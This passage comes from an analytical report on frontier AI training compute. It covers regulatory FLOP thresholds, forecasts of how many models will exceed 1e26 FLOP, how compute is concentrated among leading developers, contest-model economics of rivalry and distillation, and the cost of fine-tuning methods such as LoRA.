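Laws use different thresholds too. The European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses systemic risk, although this threshold is under review. California's SB 53 uses 1e26. The proposed international agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would regulate or ban training at thresholds from 1e22 to 1e27 FLOP. Rules with the same threshold can still cover different models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), California counts compute used in later fine-tuning toward the total. In October 2025, New York's bill also covered smaller models derived from large ones, but only if the developer spent at least $100 million on compute. Amendments agreed that December replaced the spending test with a revenue threshold of $500 million, the same as California's.

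A threshold can also depend on how much compute other models use. In July 2026, Epoch AI's database defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release. By November, it had narrowed this to the top five, which would shrink the group even if no developer had changed its plans.

The number of developers is a more useful guide to total demand than the number of models, because one yearly R&D budget can produce several models. OpenAI has eight models on the list of 33, Google six and Anthropic five, while Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia have one each. A cumulative count of models also doesn't fall when a developer leaves the field. Inflection's two models are still on the list, although Microsoft hired most of the company's staff in March 2024.

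### How many have passed 1e26?

Epoch AI estimates that three models used more than 1e26 FLOP: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. GPT-4.5 would be a fourth if it used about 2e26 FLOP, as the hardware evidence suggests. GPT-5 probably falls below 1e26 FLOP, since *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6e25.

The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, probably used 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, or about 2e26 to 5e26 FLOP. The post infers this from the hardware available at the time, so it is weaker evidence than a disclosed training run. Including these two models and GPT-4.5 brings the total to six models from four developers.

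The true number for the end of 2026 is almost certainly higher. At the October H100 price of $2.74 an hour, a 1e26 run costs about $260 million, less than 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. Meta also has enough chips, so five is a reasonable minimum for the number of developers able to train at this scale. Brookings, a US think tank, estimates that five to eight companies are covered by SB 53's rules for large developers, which apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. Brookings also states that no model had reached 1e26, which conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6e26 for Grok-3.

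### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important. It counts only distinct training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model. The projection has six inputs:

- the cost of the hardware cluster for the largest training run
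- the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys
- the length of the largest run
- the total number of notable models released each year
- the historical distribution of compute across models
- the number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute

The first three give the size of the largest run. Epoch AI assumes a $3 billion cluster for the start of 2025. At $34,000 per H100, roughly the middle of its price range, that buys about 88,000 chips. If each performs 5e14 FLOP per second for 100 days, the run totals about 3.8e26 FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok-3.

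The next step is to assign compute to the models below the largest one. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024 and measured how far each model was above or below it. The distribution is heavy-tailed, with a few models near the top and many that used far less compute. Epoch AI rescaled it to fractions of the largest run's compute and adjusted its shape so that the chosen number of models fell within a factor of ten of the largest.

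Finally, the simulation draws one value from this distribution for each model expected that year, multiplies it by the largest run's compute and counts the results above the threshold. A model with 1% of the largest run's compute is far below 1e26 when the largest run is 5e26, but reaches it when the largest run is 1e28. As the largest run grows, a fixed threshold moves from the top of the distribution, where there are few models, towards the middle, where there are many, so the count accelerates.

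Epoch AI varied three of the inputs to create three scenarios. The median scenario continues past trends. In the conservative one, investment stops growing once the clusters already under construction are finished, because progress is disappointing. The aggressive one assumes that investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and that many developers share the investment.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
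|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within tenfold of the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The aggressive scenario is hard to believe. Training all its models would take about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, but Epoch AI expected all the world's AI data centres to use around 100 gigawatts that year. The median scenario would need about 50 gigawatts. Both figures reflect Epoch AI's cuts to the largest cluster, from $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive scenario and from $300 billion to $200 billion in the median one.

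Further below the frontier, the projection misses many models. In May 2025, at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than 1e23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. The missing models matter less for total compute, because the largest runs dominate it. In the median scenario, all notable models together use about five times as much compute as the largest run.

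### Why few developers keep up with the frontier

In the median scenario, the number of models released each year with at least a tenth of the largest run's training compute grows by only 11% a year. Training compute at the frontier grows 4.6-fold a year, so to stay within that range a developer has to match the record set about 18 months earlier, which keeps rising. A fixed threshold, by contrast, gets easier to pass. If the price of compute fell in line with Epoch AI's projected 1.3-fold yearly improvement in price-performance, a 1e26 FLOP run that cost $190 million in 2025 would cost about $50 million in 2030.

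The 11% comes from extrapolating the yearly count since 2010, a trend Epoch AI calls weak, so the conservative scenario instead uses the historical median of three models a year. This choice greatly affects the count above 1e26 in the first years of the projection. It matters much less by 2030, because the frontier is then so far above 1e26 that most models over that threshold are well below the frontier.

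### A forecast that starts from total compute

A month before Epoch AI's projection, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the same kind of count in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They started with all the compute used for AI and divided it up, rather than starting with the largest run.

They had two estimates of how fast that total was growing: 3.4-fold a year, from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and 6.3-fold, from past training runs. They gave Dean's forecast three times as much weight as the other estimate, which produced a median of 4.1-fold. They assigned 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then assigned the largest model between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.

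Kumar and Manning divided up the rest using data from 2017 to 2023, in which each tenfold range of model sizes received about ten times as much compute as the range below it. Models at least a tenth the size of the largest therefore receive about 90% of the training compute, and those in the next range down about 9%. The simulation adds randomly chosen models to each range until it has used up that range's compute.

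Their median forecast is 24 models above 1e26 FLOP by the end of 2026 (90% interval 12 to 38) and 81 by the end of 2028 (45 to 148). For models above 1e25 FLOP, the medians for the same dates are 77 and 165. Epoch AI forecasts 30 models above 1e26 FLOP for almost the same date as the forecast of 24. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

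Kumar and Manning also tested thresholds that move with the frontier. Their median for new models within tenfold of the largest run so far stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. A rough calculation shows why it barely changes. If the largest model takes 16% of the year's training compute, about the middle of their range, the others within tenfold of it share 74%. If those average two-fifths of its size, there is room for about 12 of them. Total compute cancels out, so however fast it grows, the number of models changes only if compute is divided differently.

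The 90% interval for that stable median runs from 6 to 35 models a year. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the largest scales, so they gave more weight to small shares for the largest model. If a few companies pull away from the rest instead, the count will be closer to the bottom of the interval.

### The forecasts and the record

Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2025 was seven models above 1e26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's was ten. Public estimates put the number at three to six, depending on how much weight one gives the evidence that GPT-4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 passed that threshold. This range is below both medians but within Kumar and Manning's interval of 3 to 11.

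Reaching Epoch AI's figure of 30 models above 1e26 by January 2027 would have taken about 24 more models during 2026, or nearly five from each of the five leading developers. OpenAI placed eight models on the 1e25 list in a little over two years, roughly 3.5 a year, which is more than any other developer. If all five had matched that pace above 1e26, the total by January 2027 would be about 24. The real number is probably between Epoch AI's conservative figure of 10 and 24.

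Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a shortage of chips as one of two reasons why very large runs were rare in 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI began the year with about 500,000 GPUs, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months. He did not expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the first such models arrive in early 2026, about a year after Grok-3.

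The other reason was that training models to reason gave similar improvements for much less compute. Neither reason implies weak demand for training compute overall. Developers used their chips for experiments and post-training instead, and a count of large models doesn't include that compute.

### Entry and exit since 2025

Several new laboratories have raised enough money to train large models, but little of their compute is in place. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, reports that Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, and uses Google's TPUs. Thinking Machines Lab agreed with Nvidia in March 2026 to deploy at least one gigawatt of chips. FutureSearch's median forecast is that the company will have 0.7 gigawatts available by the end of 2028, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2024. It forecasts 0.11 gigawatts for Ineffable Intelligence,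 another new laboratory.

Reflection AI has a firmer contract, under which it pays SpaceX $150 million a month for Nvidia GB300 chips through 2029. FutureSearch estimates Reflection's total capacity at 0.08 to 0.12 gigawatts and the power needed for each chip at about 3.1 kilowatts, which implies around 32,000 chips. Even if they were only as fast as the older B200, these chips could complete a 1e26 FLOP training run in less than two months at 30% utilisation. Reflection could therefore join the developers above 1e26 FLOP while spending $1.8 billion a year with SpaceX, less than a twentieth of Anthropic's current compute bill.

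More organisations may begin training the largest models. Jeff Dean and three other well-known AI researchers founded Discovery Loop in August 2026, with Google as an investor and cloud provider. Neither Discovery Loop nor Yann LeCun's AMI Labs has disclosed how much compute it has. FutureSearch lowered its forecasts for most of these laboratories because start-ups now find it harder to raise money for hardware.

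Chinese developers are well represented above 1e25 FLOP but not above 1e26. ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai are three of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list. Z.ai's R&D compute spending in the year to June 2025 would barely have paid for one 1e26 run, and MiniMax's smaller budget would not have been enough.

Most government-backed and "sovereign" projects, which aim to give a country or institution control over its own models, are smaller still. Apertus used 6.7e24 FLOP. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) considers 3e24 FLOP enough for public services in Brazil and Mexico. *Thomson* (2026) describes a sovereign model made by further training an existing one, which took only 4.6e23 FLOP. The exception is the Saudi state oil company Aramco, whose model used 1.1e25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Such projects can add many organisations to a count of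 those training models above 1e23 FLOP without adding much compute.

No leading developer has left the field since 2025, but xAI, now SpaceXAI, has rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Colossus 1 accounts for nearly half of the 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the company had at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI has expanded Colossus 2, and a fifth of that site could complete a 1e26 FLOP run in about two weeks. The company can therefore keep training at the largest scale while earning money from its competitors' training runs.

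## How concentrated is compute, and does that change the total?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. Epoch AI published these shares in May 2026. The rest of the chips ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

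### Who used the chips

The range for OpenAI mostly reflects uncertainty about the world total. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were still in transit, in storage or half installed. Nobody publishes a count of working chips, so Epoch AI uses the number sold some months earlier, which is 16 million with a delay of one quarter and 12 million with a delay of two. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million is 11% of the larger total and 15% of the smaller. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it needed only weeks, which favours the larger total.

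In September 2026, Epoch AI released estimates for each of the five developers. The table also shows Epoch's estimates for a year earlier and each developer's share of 16 million.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Share of world total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
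| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 million | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 1.47 million | 6.13 million | | 38% |

If a longer installation delay meant the world total was only 12 million, the five would account for about 5.6 million, or 47%. That estimate allows for the delay also leaving fewer of Google's and Meta's chips working. Without that adjustment, the five would have 6.13 million, or just over half.

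The five developers' compute grew 4.2-fold in 2025 while the world's stock roughly tripled, so their combined share rose from around 27% to roughly 38%. No single developer moved far ahead of the others. OpenAI's share of the five's compute rose from 26% at the end of 2024 to 28% a year later.

The evidence for these estimates varies in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud bill gives 1.64 million, close to the figure in the table. The figure for Anthropic is based on a leaked OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's compute bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added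 much of its capacity late in the year, and that Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which make up about half of Anthropic's fleet, are cheaper than Nvidia's. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because the company has stated how many chips it installed in Memphis.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only five developers so far, all from the US. Epoch AI believes these five had the most compute in the world, but it has studied Chinese developers less closely.

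### Owning chips and using them

Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google owns far more compute than any other AI developer, but its AI lab uses roughly as much as OpenAI.

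Google is hard to place because it doesn't publish DeepMind's share of its chips. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. The other half includes DeepMind's research and consumer products as well as advertising, maps and translation. Epoch AI therefore estimates DeepMind's share of each half:

50% × 35% + 50% × 57% = 46%

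Applying this to the 3.4 million H100-equivalents that Google probably had in operation gives the 1.58 million in the table. The 35% and 57% are partly guesses. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone used about 40% of Google's compute. If so, adding DeepMind's consumer products would leave little room for Google's other internal uses.

Meta has the same problem with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. In early 2025 the company announced that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes these systems. Capital spending also pays for things other than AI, so the AI lab could still have received most of the AI spending. For example, if AI took 70% of the budget and the core business took 51%, recommendation systems could have received as little as 30% of the AI spending. Epoch AI's central estimate is that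 Meta's lab used 52% of the company's working chips, plus a small amount of rented capacity.

Ownership could affect the total through the price of compute. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the big cloud companies invested in AI developers and then charged them rates above the competitive level, which the developers had to accept. OpenAI paid an average of about $2.03 per H100-equivalent-hour in 2025, by the calculation in an earlier section, while a SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025 implies $1.30 to $1.60 on new three-year contracts. This gap is consistent with the argument, but OpenAI had signed many of its contracts earlier, when chips cost more to rent, and a cloud bill also covers other services.

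A developer inside a company that makes its own chips pays much less. Epoch AI infers that DeepMind's cost was under $1 per H100-equivalent-hour, because Google's TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips and DeepMind doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

AI compute has moved from public institutions to companies. In Pilz and colleagues' data, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the shift toward companies is more reliable than the exact percentages.

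### Why so few developers?

Training a large model costs the same whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that serving each extra customer costs little by comparison, and that one model can be adapted to many industries. A developer with more customers can therefore spread its training cost over more revenue.

A textbook model of competition shows how fixed costs limit the number of firms. If customers spend S in total and N equal firms share the market, each earns S/N² before fixed costs. Profit falls faster than market share because more competition also lowers prices. Firms enter until this profit only just covers the fixed cost F, so

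N = √(S/F)

A $100 billion market with a fixed cost of $4 billion can support five firms. If the market grows to $400 billion and the fixed cost stays the same, it can support ten.

The fixed cost of training has risen. Korinek and Vipra argue that rising costs reduce the number of firms a market of a given size can support, while market growth increases it, and they were unsure which would rise faster. In 2025 the market grew faster than costs, as the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to about $8 billion.

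But more revenue can cause developers to spend more. The economist John Sutton developed this idea in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), which distinguishes fixed costs that technology sets, such as the price of a factory, from those that firms choose, such as advertising. He called the chosen ones endogenous sunk costs ("sunk" because a firm can't get the money back). Attracting extra customers is worth more in a larger market, so firms raise this spending as the market grows. In the example, if F rises from $4 billion to $16 billion while the market grows to $400 billion, there is still room for only five firms.

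A later book applied the theory to R&D. *Technological concentrations*, a review of that book in Times Higher Education, describes Sutton's measure alpha, which is how much a firm can benefit from its R&D spending. When alpha is high, a firm that outspends its rivals can take many of their customers, and the market stays concentrated however large it becomes. Alpha is probably high for general-purpose AI models, since a better base model can improve a developer's products in coding, search and customer service at once. It would be lower if most customers were satisfied with cheap models for simple tasks.

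Korinek and Vipra also consider whether the market could tip towards one dominant developer, as several digital platform markets did. Network effects are weaker for AI models than for platforms, because one person's use of ChatGPT does little for other users. Customers' reluctance to switch pushes both industries towards concentration. Unlike in platform markets, a developer with better internal models can use them to build the next ones faster. That was mostly a prediction in 2024, but Claude now leads a substantial part of Anthropic's R&D work.

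Competition was still fierce when Korinek and Vipra wrote. OpenAI's GPT-4 had been clearly ahead in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had models that ranked above the original version. The leading models were so similar that users preferred OpenAI's best to the fourth-ranked model only about 58% of the time. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. Attracting customers has been harder for xAI than reaching the top three, and its successor has since rented much of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

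### How smaller developers catch up

A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can reduce the amount it needs by developing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of their models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that such reductions narrow the gap only if they help small developers more than large ones. If both need a third as much compute as before, the gap is still tenfold, but if only the small developer does, the gap falls to about 3.3-fold.

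Epoch AI sees little reason to expect small developers to find better methods faster than large ones. A shortage of compute encourages efficiency, and DeepSeek has produced several important innovations. But testing new methods also takes compute, and large developers can pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

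Others can copy a new AI system quickly, sometimes with less compute. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months from the limited details then public. The team's system used about half the compute and scored 80 on a test where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and may have used a tenth as much training compute, although the estimate for o1 is speculative.

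Ideas also spread from smaller developers to large ones. Large developers read the same research papers and can study open-weight models in detail, and researchers move in both directions. A follower that learns of a new method still needs months to train a model with it, and by then the leader has moved on to newer methods. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on other R&D than on final training runs, so copying hasn't saved them the cost of their own experiments.

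Training on a stronger model's outputs, often called distillation, favours followers more clearly, because the leader has no better model to learn from. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 of R1's answers, or about 4 billion tokens. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 62% on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 97% and 72%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science, where guessing would score about 25%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which may have yielded 100 billion tokens.

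Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold but probably not tenfold. Followers would still have to do their own reinforcement learning, and leaders could keep their best models private or restrict who uses them.

Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, so effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. At that rate, by a rough calculation, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good algorithms is about ten months behind. If distillation reduces the compute gap from tenfold to 3.3-fold, the delay is about five months.

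Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that this lag had stayed roughly constant, even though the gap in training compute had grown. The lag also depends on which developers publish their models' parameters. Baidu switched to open weights for ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example, while Alibaba keeps its best models closed.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that open-weight competition drives prices down towards the cost of running a model, so developers cannot recover their fixed costs. Token prices fell sharply in 2026, but Anthropic's revenue kept growing, which suggests that many customers will pay for a model that is only a few months ahead. If competitors copied models faster, developers would have less time to earn back their training costs. They might then find each training run less attractive, or they might train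 new models more often to stay ahead.

### What rivalry does to total spending

Economists use contest models to study rivals that spend money to win a prize. In the simplest version, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. A rival that spends x while the others together spend Y expects a profit of

V × x/(x + Y) − x

where V is the value of the prize. One more dollar raises its expected winnings by V × Y/(x + Y)², and it stops spending when that is worth exactly one dollar. If N equal rivals all reason in this way, each spends V(N−1)/N² and all of them together spend V(N−1)/N.

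| Equal rivals | Each spends | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.50V |
| 3 | 0.22V | 0.67V |
| 4 | 0.19V | 0.75V |
| 5 | 0.16V | 0.80V |
| 10 | 0.09V | 0.90V |

Going from two rivals to five raises total spending by 60%, even though each rival spends over a third less because its chance of winning is smaller. Adding a sixth would raise the total by only 4%, and losing one of the five would lower it by 6%. Even unlimited entry could add no more than 25%, whereas OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. With about five leading developers, the value of the prize matters much more in this model than the number of rivals.

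The order in which rivals act can matter as much as their number. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that three rivals who spend one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones spent, spend 0.79V in total, which is more than four rivals who choose at the same time. AI developers often announce their largest compute contracts, so the table may understate their spending. Studies reviewed in *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* also found that people in laboratory experiments often spend more than these models predict.

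A long race can have the opposite effect. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that when two rivals fight a series of battles for one prize, their expected total spending is always less than the value of the prize. One reason is that a rival that has fallen far behind has less to gain from spending more.

### Where the model fails

Real developers don't all pay the same price for compute. Suppose that one of the five pays half as much as the others, which is roughly DeepMind's position if Epoch AI's cost estimate is right. In the model, total spending falls from 0.80V to 0.64V, but the five buy 11% more compute because the favoured developer buys so much at half price. That developer would have 56% of the five's compute. DeepMind actually had about 26%, perhaps because its real cost advantage is smaller than the difference in price. When Google assigns a chip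 to DeepMind, it gives up the rent it could charge another customer.

In the model, even a modest disadvantage can keep newcomers out. When five equal rivals are already competing, a sixth loses money if it pays over 25% more than they do for the same useful compute. A small developer that rents at higher prices and achieves lower utilisation could easily exceed that threshold. Distillation might lower its effective cost, but matching an earlier AI model isn't enough to win if customers pay mainly for the best one.

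Spending more on compute doesn't reliably win a larger share of the market, either. Anthropic accounted for about 30% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute spending in 2025, but more than 60% of their combined revenue run rate by August 2026. The gap remains large even after allowing for differences in how the two companies count revenue.

Treating the prize as fixed causes a larger error. The combined run rate of these two companies more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, partly because their models became useful for more kinds of work. In the model, a monopolist spends nothing, but a real one would still train better AI models if they brought in new customers.

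In the simple model, doubling the prize doubles total spending. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that this result changes when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If costs rise with the square of effort, doubling the prize quadruples spending, so rivals spend a larger share of the prize. AI developers face rising costs when they need capacity quickly, as Anthropic did when it paid extra for short-term contracts. Their spending could therefore grow faster than the prize, but not indefinitely, because it would eventually exceed what they could hope to win.

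The model also measures spending, not the amount of computation. If the developers already used every chip, the extra 60% in spending from having five rivals instead of two would only raise prices, as in the earlier example of a sixth developer. For now, they can still take chips from other users. A later section considers how long that can last.

A shift of chips to the five developers could raise training compute more than an extra rival would. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025. If all five developers did the same, increasing their share of 16 million H100-equivalents from 38% to 50% would raise their R&D compute by about 30%. The world total would grow by less if the chips' previous users had also been training models on them.

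Mergers could reduce the total by more than the model's 6%, because two developers often run similar experiments. Suppose each spends $6 billion on R&D compute, $0.6 billion of it on final training runs. If half of their other R&D overlaps, a combined company could get the same results for $8.1 billion instead of $10.8 billion. If it also trained one set of models instead of two, it would spend $8.7 billion in total, 27.5% less than the $12 billion the two spent separately. It might spend the savings on new experiments, though, especially if it still had strong rivals. Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023, but no public figures show how much duplicated research the merger eliminated.

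## How does fine-tuning work, and what does it cost?

Organisations that can't match the leading developers' budgets can still adapt one of their models, because fine-tuning needs only a small fraction of the compute used to train the base model. A typical job costs about as much as renting a few chips for a day. The leading developers use the same methods on their own models, but their reinforcement learning can take as much compute as pre-training.

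### Updating every parameter

Full fine-tuning continues the original training on new examples, such as contracts or customer conversations, and adjusts every parameter.

The main obstacle to fine-tuning is memory. For each parameter, the chips store the parameter itself, its gradient (how the latest examples suggest changing it) and two running averages of past gradients. At two bytes per number, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 560 GB. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the minimum and recommends at least eight A100s, older Nvidia chips with up to 80 GB of memory each. Many systems store the running averages at four bytes each for accuracy, which raises the total to 840 GB.

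### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, greatly reduces the memory. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables called weight matrices. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their scaled product to W:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the change. B starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

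An 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix W has 67.1 million parameters. At rank 16, B is 8,192 × 16 and A is 16 × 8,192, so together they have 262,144 trainable parameters, 1/256 as many as W. Their product can still change every number in W, but only in combinations of 16 patterns, which is enough for many tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites research by Aghajanyan and colleagues suggesting that adapting a 175-billion-parameter model to one task may take fewer than 10,000 independent adjustments.

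The chips have to store gradients and running averages only for the thin matrices, which are together called an adapter. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the same guide puts the memory at 145 GB, almost all of it for the frozen parameters. That fits on two A100s. Hu and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021), where it cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 by a factor of three and the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

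The amount of computation falls much less. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) counts the operations for one N × N weight matrix and one token:

| Step | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Process the token | N² | N² |
| Pass the error back to earlier layers | N² | N² |
| Work out how to change W | N² | none |
| Process and train the adapter | none | 6Nr |

Each entry counts multiply-add pairs, so N² is 2 FLOP per parameter. LoRA skips only the third step. It still has to pass the error back through the frozen matrices, because the adapters in earlier layers need it. With N = 8,192 and r = 16, LoRA uses 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning, or about 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the usual 6.

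Quantised LoRA (QLoRA), which Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023, also compresses the frozen parameters, typically to four bits each. The 70 billion parameters then take up 35 GB instead of 140 GB, so the job can fit on a single 80 GB chip. The chip converts the parameters back to higher precision before using them, so quantisation saves memory but doesn't reduce the FLOP needed.

### The price of one job

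Fully fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes

6 × 70e9 × 1e8 = 4.2e19 FLOP

An H100 at 30% utilisation completes this fine-tuning run in about 39 hours, which costs just under $80 at $2 an hour. Eight H100s would take about five hours. Pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 150,000 times as much compute.

The cost of fine-tuning depends on the same assumptions as the cost of a large run. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15–35% for supervised fine-tuning, as it does for pre-training. The table uses the October 2026 H100 prices given earlier, $2.74 for actual transactions and $3.53 for the median advertised rate.

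| Job | Chip-hours | Price per hour | Total | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 30% utilisation | 26 | $2.00 | $52 | $0.52 |
| Full, 30% utilisation | 39 | $2.00 | $79 | $0.79 |
| Full, 30% utilisation | 39 | $2.74 | $108 | $1.08 |
| Full, 30% utilisation | 39 | $3.53 | $139 | $1.39 |
| Full, 15% utilisation | 79 | $3.53 | $278 | $2.78 |

Fine-tuning services commonly charge by the training token, so the last column shows roughly what the chips would cost such a service. The service's price also has to cover staff, idle capacity and profit.

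### What the $80 leaves out

A fine-tuner rarely gets the settings right on the first attempt. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a fully open 32-billion-parameter model, describes training on instruction examples with four different learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment to the model. Each trial used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 GPU-hours. Evaluating the results, merging models and confirming the final one took another 12 hours. Trying four learning rates on the $80 job would raise its cost to about $315 before any evaluation.

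Data can cost far more than compute. If a specialist paid $50 an hour spends ten minutes writing each of 1,000 examples, the examples cost more than $8,000, a hundred times as much as the compute, and supply only a small part of 100 million tokens. Existing records are cheaper to use, but someone still has to select and clean them.

Outsiders who use reinforcement learning pay much more for compute, even with small models. *Glasseek* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model to search the web. Supervised training on examples took about 240 GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning took another 1,536. At $2 per GPU-hour, the two stages cost about $480 and $3,100. The reinforcement learning used 12,800 attempts at answering questions, at about seven GPU-minutes each.

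The training method can affect cost more than the price of chips does. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports training a research agent for about $1,700 in total, compared with over $30,000 for an earlier system, DR Tulu. Most of the saving came from grading the agent's answers in more detail, which let it learn in 140 training steps instead of 1,900. About $180 of the $1,700 went to requests to other models, more than twice the compute cost of the 70-billion-parameter job above.

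### When is LoRA as good as full fine-tuning?

Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on the amounts of data typical of post-training, provided that the adapters cover all the weight matrices and have enough capacity for the data. The company promotes fine-tuning for customising models, so it has an interest in this result, but its experiments were thorough. It tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, and tried different learning rates for each condition. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so comparing them at the same rate would be unfair to at least one of them.

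Where the adapters go also affects performance. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the other main layers, even with the same number of trainable parameters. Using both did no better than leaving out the attention adapters. Hu and colleagues had recommended adapting only the attention layers, which may explain some of the weaker results in later studies.

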